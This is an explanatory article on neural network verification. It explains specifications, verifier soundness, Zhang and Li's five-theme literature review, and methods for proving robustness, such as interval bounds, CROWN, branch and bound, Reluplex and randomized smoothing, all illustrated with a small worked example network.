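# How research on neural network verification is divided: robustness, failure resilience, test completeness, safety of learned control, and interpretability

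## What does it mean to verify a neural network?

Neural network verification is the study of how to establish that a trained neural network meets a stated requirement. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but a network gets its behaviour from a training algorithm, which adjusts the network's numerical parameters until it fits a set of examples. Engineers build these networks into collision-avoidance systems, cars and medical devices. Running a network on a large sample of inputs catches some mistakes but cannot catch all of them, because the possible inputs are effectively infinite. A network that does well on the sample may still go wrong on an input outside it, as Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*.

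In *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, Zhang and Li (2019) sorted research on such software into five themes: robustness, failure resilience, test completeness, the safety of control software, and interpretability. Researchers working on each theme seek a different kind of assurance, but they share a small vocabulary.

### A network as a function

A feedforward network, the simplest kind, is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. It consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds the results together with a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function called the activation. A common activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). In a classifier,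 the output list holds one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the network's prediction.

Two ReLU neurons are enough to show most of what matters in verification:

N(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

All the weights are 1 or −1, and all the biases are 0. The network N accepts an input when its output is positive and rejects it otherwise. At the reference input (1, 0.5), the two sums are 1.5 and 0.5, so the output is 1 and N accepts. At (1, −0.1), the sums are 0.9 and 1.1, so the output is −0.2 and N rejects.

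Anyone can work out by hand what N does, but trained networks are harder to understand, even tiny ones. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) compares two three-neuron networks. One has weights of 0, 1 and −1 and computes exactly the larger of its two inputs. The other has the same shape but weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. It turns (3, 2) into 3.049 and (4, 9) into 9.026, which looks like the maximum with some error. A reader can't tell from the weights how large the error can get elsewhere, and finding out requires reasoning about all inputs at once.

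### The standard question

Most verifiers, meaning programs that attempt such proofs, handle questions of a single form. Given a network f, a condition P on the inputs and a condition Q on the outputs, does f(x) satisfy Q for every input x that satisfies P? Together, P and Q are the specification. An input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q is a counterexample, and a single counterexample proves that the network does not meet the specification.

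The oldest benchmark in the field gives an example of P and Q. It uses networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes a network that receives five measurements, including the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, and picks one of five advisories. One property requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and moving towards the aircraft. Here P is a set of ranges for the five measurements, and Q is a constraint on which advisory the network picks.

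For N, let P be the condition that x1 and x2 are each within 0.3 of their values in the reference input, so that x1 runs from 0.7 to 1.3 and x2 from 0.2 to 0.8. Let Q be the condition that N accepts. The specification holds, and the proof has two cases. If x1 is at least x2, neither sum is negative and the output simplifies to 2·x2, which is at least 0.4. If x1 is smaller than x2, the second ReLU gives zero and the output is x1 + x2, which is at least 0.9. If the distance in P is increased to 0.6, the specification fails, and (1, −0.1) is a counterexample.

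### Soundness and completeness

A verifier can return "holds", "violated" or "unknown". Liu and colleagues call it sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "holds". They call it complete if it never returns "unknown" or reports a violation that does not exist. A sound and complete verifier that always finishes gives the right answer every time.

Many useful verifiers give up completeness to save time. For example, suppose a fast method bounds the two terms of N separately over the smaller box around the reference input. The first term lies between 0.9 and 2.1 and the second between 0 and 1.1, so the method bounds the output between −0.2 and 2.1. These bounds are correct but too loose to show that the output is always positive, because the method ignores that both terms depend on the same x1 and x2. A careful tool then returns "unknown", although the property holds.

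Completeness is possible in principle. Bollig shows that an algorithm can always decide whether a ReLU network meets its specification, if the specification can be written using linear inequalities and ordinary logic. But the problem is NP-hard, so the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case.

A verification algorithm can be sound while the program that implements it has bugs. The field's annual competition gives some idea of how often this matters. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on thirteen tools, which earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing for "unknown", and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. Eight of the thirteen had at least one result listed as an incorrect answer or a missing counterexample.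 An early prototype had 955. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one, while proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. These counts overstate unsoundness in one way, because they include claims of a violation that came without a valid counterexample as well as false proofs. But they can also miss false proofs that no rival tool refutes, because the organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance.

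If a verification tool finds a counterexample, anyone can check it by running the network on that input. But if the tool reports only that a property holds, users have to trust the result. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is for tools to also provide a checkable proof when a property holds.

Even checking a counterexample is complicated, because proofs usually treat the network as a function on real numbers, while computers round. Earlier editions of the competition let a counterexample miss the specification by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could in principle count as correct. The 2026 rules removed the tolerance on inputs and kept a small one on outputs. A counterexample that falls within the output tolerance is not penalised, but it no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof. Cordeiro and colleagues raise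 the broader concern that verifiers examine a translated, idealised copy of the network, which may differ from the program that runs in the product. They also complained that VNN-LIB, the standard language for writing specifications, had no formally defined meaning. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) fixes this by supplying a grammar, typing rules and a semantics.

### Four kinds of guarantee

Verification can give useful answers other than "proved." *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of guarantee, and N on the smaller box can illustrate each.

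A Boolean guarantee is a plain yes, or a no with a counterexample. The two-case argument above gives a yes.

An approximate guarantee bounds the true answer from one side. One example is the statement that the output lies between −0.2 and 2.1. It doesn't establish whether N always accepts, but it proves that the output never reaches 3, which would be enough for some purposes.

Converging bounds, which Huang and colleagues call an anytime approximate guarantee, are a lower and an upper limit on a quantity that tighten the longer the user lets the method run. For the smallest output of N on the box, the lower limit might start at −0.2 and the upper limit at 1, which is the output at the reference input. Both then move towards the true minimum of 0.4. A user who cares only about acceptance can stop as soon as the lower limit rises above zero.

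A statistical guarantee comes with a margin of error. If someone draws 1,000 inputs at random from the box and N accepts them all, then with 95 per cent confidence N rejects less than 0.3 per cent of the box. That still leaves room for rejected inputs, and an attacker would search for them instead of picking at random. Huang and colleagues require a mathematical proof for the other three kinds of guarantee and treat the statistical kind as a fallback where a proof is too hard to get.

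### System, environment and specification

The question about P and Q concerns a network on its own. Formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves things about programs and circuits, normally consider a system together with its environment. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ. The verifier determines whether S satisfies Φ when it operates in E. If it does not, the verifier usually also returns an error trace, which is a run of the system that ends in a violation of Φ.

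Writing down E makes assumptions explicit. In an example from *Trustworthy AI* (2020), E might be a model of the operating system in which a device driver runs. For a controller, E models the physical surroundings through which each action affects the next sensor readings. When a network is studied on its own, P has to include all such assumptions.

A proof needs all three inputs, and with neural networks the property is often missing. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) compares this with one of the first program proofs, in which Alan Turing showed in 1949 that a routine for computing factorials was correct. Turing could prove this because the factorial has a mathematical definition to check the routine against. No such definition exists for recognising a cat, which is why people use neural networks to do it.

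*CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) considers a self-driving car that must not run over pedestrians, and splits the requirement in two: the car detects every pedestrian, and it avoids every pedestrian it detects. The detection half, stated formally, would be "for every image that contains a pedestrian, the network reports the pedestrian". P then has to separate the images that contain pedestrians, in any weather and from any camera angle, from all other possible grids of pixels, most of which are noise. No exact description of the images with pedestrians exists. Q is no easier to write, since it has to specify where the pedestrians in a given image are. A formula that could do so without error would already be a perfect pedestrian detector, and the network would be unnecessary.

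Compare a requirement on the whole car. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, consider an automatic emergency braking system, in which a network looks at camera images and a controller applies the brakes. The requirement fits on one line:

At all times: if the vehicle is moving, then distance(vehicle, obstacle) > Δ

Here Δ is the minimum safe distance. The formula refers to positions and motion, which physics defines well enough, and has no terms for pedestrians, pixels or networks. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry conclude that the learned component may not need a formal specification, and that engineers should instead specify the system's end-to-end behaviour.

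This is good advice, but it is hard to follow, because a proof of the distance requirement needs a model of everything the car may meet. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry themselves suspect that nobody can list all the relevant variables for rush-hour traffic, and a model loose enough to include every possibility tends to produce too many false alarms. The one-line formula also doesn't specify what the detector has to get right. Seshia, Desai and colleagues can derive constraints on the network's inputs from the system's requirement, but they describe these as guidance on where to look for counterexamples, not as a specification for the network.

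A simulator can partly make up for the definition that nobody can write, because it draws images from explicit settings, such as the number of pedestrians and where they stand. Girard-Satabin and colleagues include the simulator in the verification problem and require that, for every setting s, the network's output on the image drawn from s fits s. They proved such a property for a toy driving task. The guarantee covers every scene the simulator can generate, but it applies to real streets only as far as the simulator resembles them.

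Researchers also settle for partial properties. Robustness is the most popular because it doesn't require the definition. Researchers take an image that a person has already labelled and check whether the network's decision stays the same for all images close to it.

### Verification, testing and validation

Writers use "verification" in two senses. In the narrow sense, which Huang and colleagues adopt, verification must provide a provable guarantee, while testing runs the network on chosen cases to find faults or build confidence. In the broad sense, common in safety engineering, verification is any activity that checks a system against its requirements, including testing, simulation, analysis and monitoring in operation. Authors differ on where the boundary lies. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry apply even the term "formal verification" to simulation methods that search for violations of a formal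 specification without guaranteeing to find them all. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives an intermediate definition of verification, as methods that provide "high confidence" that a system will satisfy formal constraints. Zhang and Li pair the terms in the phrase "testing and verification", and their five themes fit only the broad sense, since several of them contain little proof.

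Validation is separate from verification in either sense, and means checking whether the requirements are the right ones. Suppose a correct proof shows that N accepts every input within 0.3 of the reference input. If sensor noise in the real device shifts readings by up to 0.6, the device can still reject inputs it should accept, even though the proof remains correct. The mistake is in P, and no verifier will find it because verifiers take P as given. Similarly, a tool can prove that the ACAS Xu network never advises "clear of conflict" within certain ranges of distance and angle, but only people who know about aircraft can judge whether those ranges are the right ones to check.

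The word "completeness" causes confusion in this literature because it has three unrelated uses. A complete verifier always reaches a correct verdict on the question put to it. Test completeness is how far a set of tests covers what needed testing. In safety standards, completeness concerns the requirements. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 demands a safety case, which Zhang and Li describe as an argument that the safety requirements are complete and that evidence shows the product satisfies them. A project can have a complete verifier and still have tests that cover too little and requirements that omit a hazard that later causes an accident.

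### The five themes

With these terms in place, the themes that Zhang and Li named come down to one sentence each.

- Robustness research tries to ensure that small changes to an input, whether accidental or malicious, do not change the network's decision.
- Research on failure resilience tries to keep the network's behaviour acceptable when the hardware or software under or around it goes wrong.
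- Work on test completeness measures how much of a network, or of the situations it will meet, a set of tests has exercised, and generates new tests to fill the gaps.
- Work on the safety of learned control tries to show that a physical system stays out of dangerous states when a neural network makes some or all of its control decisions.
- Interpretability research tries to let people understand why a network gives the outputs it does, or how it computes them.

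## Where do the five themes come from?

The five themes come from a literature review by Zhang and Li, two computer scientists at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. They collected 83 papers on testing and verifying neural networks and sorted most of them by research aim. They submitted the review to the journal *Information and Software Technology* in April 2019, and it was published in March 2020. The review is systematic, meaning that they followed a written protocol for finding and selecting papers and reported it so that others can check the work. As far as they knew, it was the first systematic review of the subject. Hains, Jakobsson and Khmelevsky (2018) had surveyed the safety of deep learning, but without such a protocol and with only 21 papers.

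The review is about control software for safety-critical cyber-physical systems. In these systems, computers monitor and control something physical through sensors and actuators, as in a self-driving car, a drone or an automatic insulin pump. Zhang's doctoral project was about the same systems. DTU RiskLab's summary of the project, *Integrated safety and security analysis of cyber-physical systems*, describes robustness to perturbed inputs as crucial in autonomous driving.

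### Finding the papers

The search covered six digital libraries (Scopus, IEEE Xplore, Compendex, the ACM Digital Library, SpringerLink and Web of Science) and the period from January 2011 to November 2018. To count as a hit, a paper had to match a term from each of four groups:

- a kind of system, such as "cyber-physical system", "self-driving car" or "smart grid"
- an activity, such as "verification", "test" or "certification"
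- "safety" or "functional safety"
- "deep learning", "deep neural networks", "autonomous decision" or "autonomous agent"

The search terms do not include robustness, hardware faults or interpretability, so Zhang and Li did not build their themes into the search. But the search could therefore find an interpretability paper only if the paper mentioned both safety and one of the listed kinds of system, and many interpretability papers mention neither.

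The search returned 1,046 hits, or 950 papers without duplicates. Zhang screened these in stages, discussing the decisions with Li, who cross-checked each stage. They narrowed the papers to 254 by title and keywords, then to 105 by abstract, and finally to 27 after reading introductions and conclusions. To be included, a paper had to concern safety-critical systems, either in general or in a particular application, and aim to test or verify modern neural networks, which the review defines as networks with more than one layer. The review excluded papers that were not peer-reviewed, not in English or not available in full text.

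They then read the 27 papers in full and followed up their references, a procedure called snowballing. This added 56 papers from 2011 to 2018 and brought the total to 83.

### Sorting them into themes

Zhang and Li left four of the 83 papers out of the sorting because those papers dealt mainly with high-level ideas and did not describe a detailed method. The four appear in their full list but not in their table of themes. Three concern formal verification, including *Toward scalable verification for safety-critical deep networks* by Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018).

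For the other 79 papers, they used thematic analysis, a method for finding patterns in texts. The researcher first extracts the relevant information from each paper, in this case its goal, technique, main contribution and limitations, and labels it with short descriptions called codes. The researcher then groups related codes into themes, groups those into broader themes, and assesses whether the result is trustworthy.

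For example, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) proposed a way to detect adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make the network get them wrong. Zhang and Li grouped this paper with five others on detection. They formed the robustness theme by combining that group with three more, on understanding adversarial examples, limiting the harm they do, and using them to train better networks.

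The published review lists the themes, the sub-themes and the papers in each, but not the codes, so a reader can dispute where a paper was placed but can't retrace how the groups were formed.

Zhang and Li arrived at this classification:

| Theme | Papers | Sub-themes |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 17 | Understanding adversarial examples and their effects (7), detecting them (6), reducing their impact (2), using them to improve robustness (2) |
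| Failure resilience | 11 | None |
| Test completeness | 7 | None |
| Safety properties of systems with networks | 13 | None |
| Interpretability | 31 | Explaining a specific decision (19), explaining a network's internal logic (6), visualising internal layers to help find errors (6) |

They define robustness as a network's "ability to cope with erroneous inputs". These inputs can be adversarial examples or data that are wrong by accident, but all four sub-themes are about adversarial examples.

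The failure-resilience theme includes work on correcting errors that radiation causes in graphics processors and on running several different networks side by side so that they don't all fail together. It also includes a paper by Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) on robots that predict when their vision systems are about to fail.

Under test completeness, the review distinguishes black-box testing, which aims to cover all the ways the system may be used, from white-box testing, which aims to exercise every neuron. It also includes metamorphic testing, which can both generate test cases and check their results.

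The safety theme is harder to define. Zhang and Li introduce it through formal verification of properties such as always staying within a safe region. But they also include methods that search for violations without proving their absence, and a proposal for monitoring a system while it runs. Several of the 13 papers prove properties of a network alone, with no physical system involved.

Zhang and Li say that the three sub-themes of interpretability can overlap. For example, they put LIME, a method for explaining single predictions, in the visualisation group in their table but in the group on specific decisions in their text.

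### Two choices that shaped the result

A 2003 survey by Taylor and colleagues sorted papers by technique, but Zhang and Li sorted them by aim. Zhang and Li argued that many traditional verification techniques no longer work well on neural networks, and that the old categories might hold back the search for new techniques. Sorting by aim also lets an engineer who worries about failing hardware find error-correcting algorithms and redundant networks under one theme, whereas a list of techniques would separate them.

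The disadvantage of grouping papers by aim is that a single technique can appear in several themes. Guo and colleagues' DLFuzz (2018), for instance, generates adversarial inputs but is in the test-completeness theme because its purpose is to exercise as many neurons as possible. Aims are also harder to identify than techniques, since people can disagree about a paper's main purpose even when it is clear which solver it uses.

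Zhang and Li also chose to give each paper exactly one theme. They acknowledge that some papers fitted more than one, and they assigned each paper by its major contribution to balance accuracy against simplicity. As a result, the five counts add up to 79 and look like the sizes of five separate bodies of work. The table doesn't show how many papers had a second theme. At least two did, since Zhang and Li list two of the robustness papers as contributions to complete testing when they later compare the research with the safety standard IEC 61508.

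### How far the sample can be trusted

The review discusses several threats to its validity. The researchers may have missed relevant papers, which they tried to prevent by using six libraries, refining the search terms over several trial runs, and snowballing. Their judgement may have influenced which papers they selected, so they recorded reasons for exclusion. Zhang alone extracted the data, and Li verified them.

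Zhang and Li also concede that other researchers might have arrived at different themes. To reduce this risk, they presented their preliminary findings at a doctoral seminar and to two research groups at their university, one working on autonomous vehicles and the other on autonomous ships. The audiences agreed with the design and the results. This is a fairly weak check, because people who see a finished classification are likely to find it reasonable. Having two people code the papers independently and reporting how often they agreed would have been a stronger check, but the review includes no such figure.

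Zhang and Li treat snowballing as a protection against missed papers, but it supplied two thirds of the sample and deserves more suspicion than they give it. They mostly followed references backwards, from a paper to the older works it cites, which favours widely cited works. In deep learning, those are often general papers with no connection to safety. *Distilling the knowledge in a neural network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), one of the 31 interpretability papers, is about compressing a collection of networks into a single one that is easier to deploy. Zhang and Li note that this technique was originally meant to save computation and that other researchers later applied it to interpretability. It is hard to see how the paper meets the requirement of a safety-critical context.

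The review classifies 59 of the 83 papers as concerning safety-critical systems in general rather than a particular application. Cars account for 13, aircraft and drones for 5, robots for 5 and health care for 1. The search terms included "smart grid", but none of the selected papers was about power grids. Zhang and Li looked into why and found that grid operators mainly use AI for economic problems, such as predicting energy use.

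So a review of control software draws largely on papers about neural networks in general. This is partly an advantage for describing neural network verification as a whole, since themes drawn only from papers on cars and aircraft might not fit other uses. But the list of selected papers doesn't show which came from the database search and which from snowballing, so readers can't check whether the same five themes would have emerged from the original 27 papers.

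Zhang and Li also break their own rule against including papers that are not peer-reviewed, since they count 25 of the 83 papers as preprints. They explain that they kept preprints because the field was young and unfinished work could still be valuable. That is a sensible policy, but it conflicts with their exclusion criteria. Still, fewer than 25 of the papers never went through peer review. For example, they count DeepTest, a tool for testing self-driving cars, as a preprint, but their bibliography lists its 2018 publication at a major software engineering conference.

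By the review's classification, 51 papers tested a method in experiments or simulations, 26 evaluated one in a real-world context, and 6 proposed a solution without evaluating it empirically.

### What the counts do and do not measure

The sample can't show how much researchers cared about each theme, even though it contains over four times as many papers on interpretability as on test completeness. Adadi and Berrada (2018) reviewed 381 papers on explainable AI, compared with 31 in the interpretability theme here. Riccio (2020) found 70 studies on testing machine-learning systems, compared with 7 in the test-completeness theme. Both reviews had a wider scope than safety-critical control, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But they show that the size of a theme depends heavily on where the reviewers looked and how they drew its boundaries.

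The interpretability count is also misleading because most of the papers in it describe work that Zhang and Li considered unhelpful for the purpose of their review. They write that explanations of individual predictions and visualisations of internal layers "are not meaningful for safety assurance". Those two sub-themes contain 25 of the 31 papers in interpretability, the largest theme.

They also compare academic and industrial interest in each theme. They chart the comparison, but the text gives a figure only for the whole sample, in which industry was involved in 47 of the 83 papers. They counted a paper as industrial if it had at least one author from industry or tested its method on a real industrial system, so a paper by deep-learning researchers at Google counts even if it has nothing to do with cars, aircraft or medical devices. The comparison may therefore reflect where deep-learning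 researchers work more than what the makers of safety-critical products need.

The themes mostly reflect three years of rapid growth, because 68 of the 83 papers appeared in 2016 or later and the search ended in November 2018. Later papers might not fall into the same groups.

Reviews of related topics published soon afterwards used different divisions. Riccio sorted the 70 testing studies into 11 groups by the problem they addressed. The most active areas were generating test inputs automatically and building test oracles, which decide whether an output is correct. *Systematic Literature Review of Validation Methods for AI Systems* (2021) covers 90 papers on AI systems in realistic settings and divides the methods into trials, simulation, model-centred validation and expert opinion. It also lists ways to keep validating a system after deployment, including failure monitors, redundancy and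 restrictions on inputs and outputs. Redundancy fits easily into the failure-resilience theme, but expert opinion has no obvious place in any of the five.

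## What does a robustness proof guarantee?

A robustness proof shows that a network's decision stays the same for every input in a stated region, usually a small box around one known input. Researchers want such proofs because of adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs that fool a network. According to *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019), Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that changes too small for people to notice could make image classifiers fail. They searched for the smallest harmful change with a general optimisation method.

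Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) found a much quicker attack. It uses the gradient, which measures how fast the network's error changes with each input number. The attacker moves every input number by the same amount e, up or down, whichever increases the error. Madry and colleagues (2017) took many small steps and moved the result back within the allowed distance after each one. This attack is called projected gradient descent, or PGD, and many verifiers still run it before attempting a proof.

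The two-neuron network N from the first section computes ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) and accepts an input if the result is positive. Near the reference input (1, 0.5), the output is 2·x2, so the quick attack lowers x2 and leaves x1 unchanged. If e is 0.6, one step reaches (1, −0.1), where the output is −0.2 and N rejects. If e is 0.45, the step reaches (1, 0.05), where N still accepts.

The second attack failed, but only a proof can show that every attack would fail, including those nobody has thought of yet. Designers of defences for real networks have mistakenly relied on failed attacks instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017) broke a defence called defensive distillation with a better optimiser. Athalye and colleagues (2018) then developed an attack on networks whose gradients had been too uninformative for earlier attacks to use.

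### Local robustness

Nearly all robustness proofs concern local robustness, which means robustness around one given input. Suppose a classifier f computes a score for each label, and let c be the label it gives to the reference input x0. Then f is locally robust at x0 for the distance e if:

For every x with ‖x − x0‖∞ ≤ e, and every label i other than c: f_c(x) − f_i(x) > 0

The expression ‖x − x0‖∞ is the largest change to any single input number, so the allowed inputs form a box. Other measures of distance are possible, such as straight-line distance or the number of pixels that differ. N has only one output, so the condition is that N(x) is positive throughout the box.

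This definition does not require the label c to be correct. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, c is whatever label the network assigns to x0. A network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign can therefore still be provably robust. Even if c is correct at x0, it may be wrong elsewhere in the box. If N should reject (1, 0.1), a valid proof that N accepts everything within 0.4 of (1, 0.5) also proves that N gets (1, 0.1) wrong.

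A local proof also covers only one neighbourhood. Researchers therefore run a verifier on thousands of test images and report the certified accuracy, the share of images that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier proves local robustness. This is useful for comparing networks, but the images a camera takes in operation are not in the test set, so they have no proofs of their own unless someone runs the verifier on them too.

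Finally, a box around an image contains only some of the changes that matter. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes many pixels by large amounts, so the result is usually far outside the box. The proof also assumes that the network's weights stay fixed, but a hardware fault can change them.

The 2026 verification competition (described by Ladner and colleagues) included two benchmarks meant to cover more natural image changes. MetaRoom covers small camera movements in a room. Its designers compute the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes as the camera moves, and the verifier checks all images whose pixels stay within those ranges. The best tools proved 93 of the 100 properties and refuted 6. However, the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, far less than the vibration of any real robot. The other benchmark puts a second network in front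 of a classifier of handwritten digits. This network uses a few control numbers to produce a slanted version of an image, and the verifier lets those numbers vary within a small ball. Six tools settled all 72 cases, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for 8. As with the simulators in the first section, these proofs apply to real slanted digits only as far as the second network draws them realistically.

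### Global robustness

Global robustness concerns all inputs instead of a neighbourhood of one. The obvious definition is that any two inputs within e of each other must get the same label:

For all x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ e: f gives x and x′ the same label

This definition is too strict. If a classifier uses at least two labels and its inputs can vary continuously, there is a boundary between the labels, and inputs on either side of it can be arbitrarily close together. For example, N accepts (1, 0.001) and rejects (1, −0.001), and it would be useless without such a boundary. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) construct an image network that meets the strict definition, but only because it gives every image the same label.

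A more workable version limits how fast the output can change. If no input number changes by more than e, the output of N changes by at most 2e. So whenever N's output y is above zero, N still accepts after each input number changes by less than y/2. At (1, 0.5) the output is 1, so the guaranteed distance is 0.5, which happens to be the exact answer.

Finding a good limit is harder for a large network. The simplest method works layer by layer. Each sum in N changes by at most 2e, so this method gives a limit of 4e for the change in the difference between the two ReLUs, double the true figure. In a deep network, these overestimates multiply from layer to layer, and the final limit is often too large to be useful.

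### How a verifier proves local robustness

The simplest proofs use interval arithmetic, the fast method from the first section that bounds each ReLU separately. For N with e = 0.4, x1 lies between 0.6 and 1.4 and x2 between 0.1 and 0.9. Then x1 + x2 lies between 0.7 and 2.3, and x1 − x2 lies between −0.3 and 1.3. The first ReLU is therefore at least 0.7 and the second at most 1.3, so the output is at least 0.7 − 1.3 = −0.6, a bound too low to prove robustness.

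The bound is loose because the first ReLU is smallest when x1 is 0.6, but the second is largest when x1 is 1.4. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give an example of how this looseness gets worse with depth. They replaced some of the bounds inside a better verifier with interval arithmetic to reduce communication between processors. The computed lower bound moved by about 6 in a four-layer network and by 792 in a six-layer one.

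A linear bound keeps track of the inputs. The first ReLU in N is easy, because x1 + x2 is positive throughout the box and the ReLU leaves it unchanged. The second ReLU is unstable, meaning that its input can be positive or negative. When the input z of a ReLU ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the ReLU never exceeds the straight line that joins its values at the two ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

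Here l is −0.3 and u is 1.3, so ReLU(x1 − x2) is at most 0.8125·(x1 − x2 + 0.3). Subtracting this from x1 + x2 gives a lower bound on the output:

N(x1, x2) ≥ 0.1875·x1 + 1.8125·x2 − 0.24375

Both coefficients are positive, so the right-hand side is smallest when x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.1. Its value there is 0.05, which is above zero, so N is robust for e = 0.4.

CROWN, a widely used bound-propagation method, does the same thing for networks with many layers. It replaces each unstable ReLU with straight lines above and below it, then works backwards from the output to get a linear bound in terms of the inputs. The line below a ReLU can have any slope between 0 and 1, and a refinement called α-CROWN adjusts these slopes to tighten the bound. Adjusting them would not help with N, because N subtracts its one unstable ReLU and the proof uses only the line above it.

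With e = 0.45, the linear bound falls to −0.1 and the proof fails, although N is still robust. The proof succeeds if we split the unstable ReLU into two cases, as in the first section. If x1 − x2 is at least zero, the output is 2·x2, which is at least 0.1. Otherwise the output is x1 + x2, which is at least 0.6. The minimum output is therefore 0.1, and N is robust.

With e = 0.6, the output in the case 2·x2 can fall to −0.2. The input (1, −0.1) gives that value, so splitting into cases finds the same counterexample as the gradient attack.

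| Method | Lower bound at e = 0.4 | At e = 0.45 | At e = 0.6 | Proves robustness for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −0.6 | −0.8 | −1.4 | e below 0.25 |
| Linear bound | 0.05 | −0.1 | −0.55 | e below about 0.417 |
| Splitting the ReLU | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 | e below 0.5 |

Branch and bound is the general form of this splitting. In the usual procedure, as Ren and colleagues describe it, the verifier first applies a fast method to the whole problem. If the resulting bound is negative, it picks an unstable ReLU, splits the problem into one subproblem where the ReLU's input is positive and one where it is negative, and applies the fast method to both. It keeps splitting until every subproblem has a positive bound, it finds a counterexample, or time runs out.

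A network with n unstable ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ cases, but in practice a good bound settles most of them early. For five image classifiers, Ren and colleagues report search trees of 163 to 2,535 subproblems. They also noticed that the bound nearly always improves with each further split, so a verifier can skip several levels of the tree and go back if it has gone too far. This shortened average running times by 17 to 30 per cent. Another improvement, β-CROWN, adds the conditions created by splitting directly to the linear bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that a graphics processor can then handle thousands of subproblems at once.

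### Reluplex and the cost of exact answers

Complete verification of ReLU networks became its own field in 2017, when Katz and colleagues published Reluplex. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a classic algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as two separate variables, and at first allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. It then corrects these violations one at a time, and splits a ReLU into two cases only if the corrections keep failing.

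Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. They showed how to turn any such formula into a ReLU network and a property, so that a counterexample to the property is a choice that makes the formula true. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and most computer scientists think no algorithm can do that.

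The translation must force an input between 0 and 1 to be exactly 0 or 1, so that it can stand for false or true. One ReLU is enough. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so the property can require this expression to be zero.

This result concerns the worst case, and tools have still improved rapidly on typical cases. The first benchmark for Reluplex used the networks of the ACAS Xu aircraft system, which have 300 ReLUs each. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

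### Statistical guarantees

Some methods avoid the cost of a proof by accepting a small chance of error. The best known for robustness is randomized smoothing. It replaces the network with a vote: add random noise to the input many times, run the network on each noisy copy, and return the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that this vote is robust. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the winning label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. Then no change shorter than the following distance can alter the vote:

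R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and R is a straight-line distance.

For N at (1, 0.5) with σ = 0.25, the noise makes x2 negative in about 2.3 per cent of copies, and N rejects almost exactly those. So p is about 0.977, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2, and R is about 0.5. In practice, p has to be estimated from samples. If N accepts 977 of 1,000 noisy copies, then with 95 per cent confidence p is at least 0.967, and the guaranteed distance falls to about 0.46.

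Smoothing doesn't depend on the network's internal structure, so it works for networks of any size or design. But the guarantee applies to the vote over noisy copies of the input, not to the original network, so a deployed system has to run the network many times for each input. The guarantee also has a chance of being wrong, and the noise usually makes the classifier less accurate.

Two tools in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, include a statistical method called conformal prediction for networks that are too large for their exact methods. A third tool, SobolBox, only searches for violations and answers "holds" when the outputs it has computed appear safe. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. The rules still award them the same 10 points as a proof unless another tool finds a counterexample.

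### Training networks that a verifier can handle

Ordinary training produces networks that are easy to attack and hard to verify. Certified training tries to fix both problems. For each training image, the algorithm computes bounds on the scores over the box around the image. It then adjusts the weights so that even the worst scores within those bounds give the right label. For N and the reference input, this would mean choosing weights that raise the interval bound 1 − 4e.

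Interval arithmetic is a common choice here despite its loose bounds, because it is fast enough to run millions of times. Training also pushes the network towards weights that give tighter intervals. But a network that has to satisfy pessimistic bounds everywhere tends to be less accurate on ordinary images. Newer methods therefore combine the interval bound with the errors that an attack finds.

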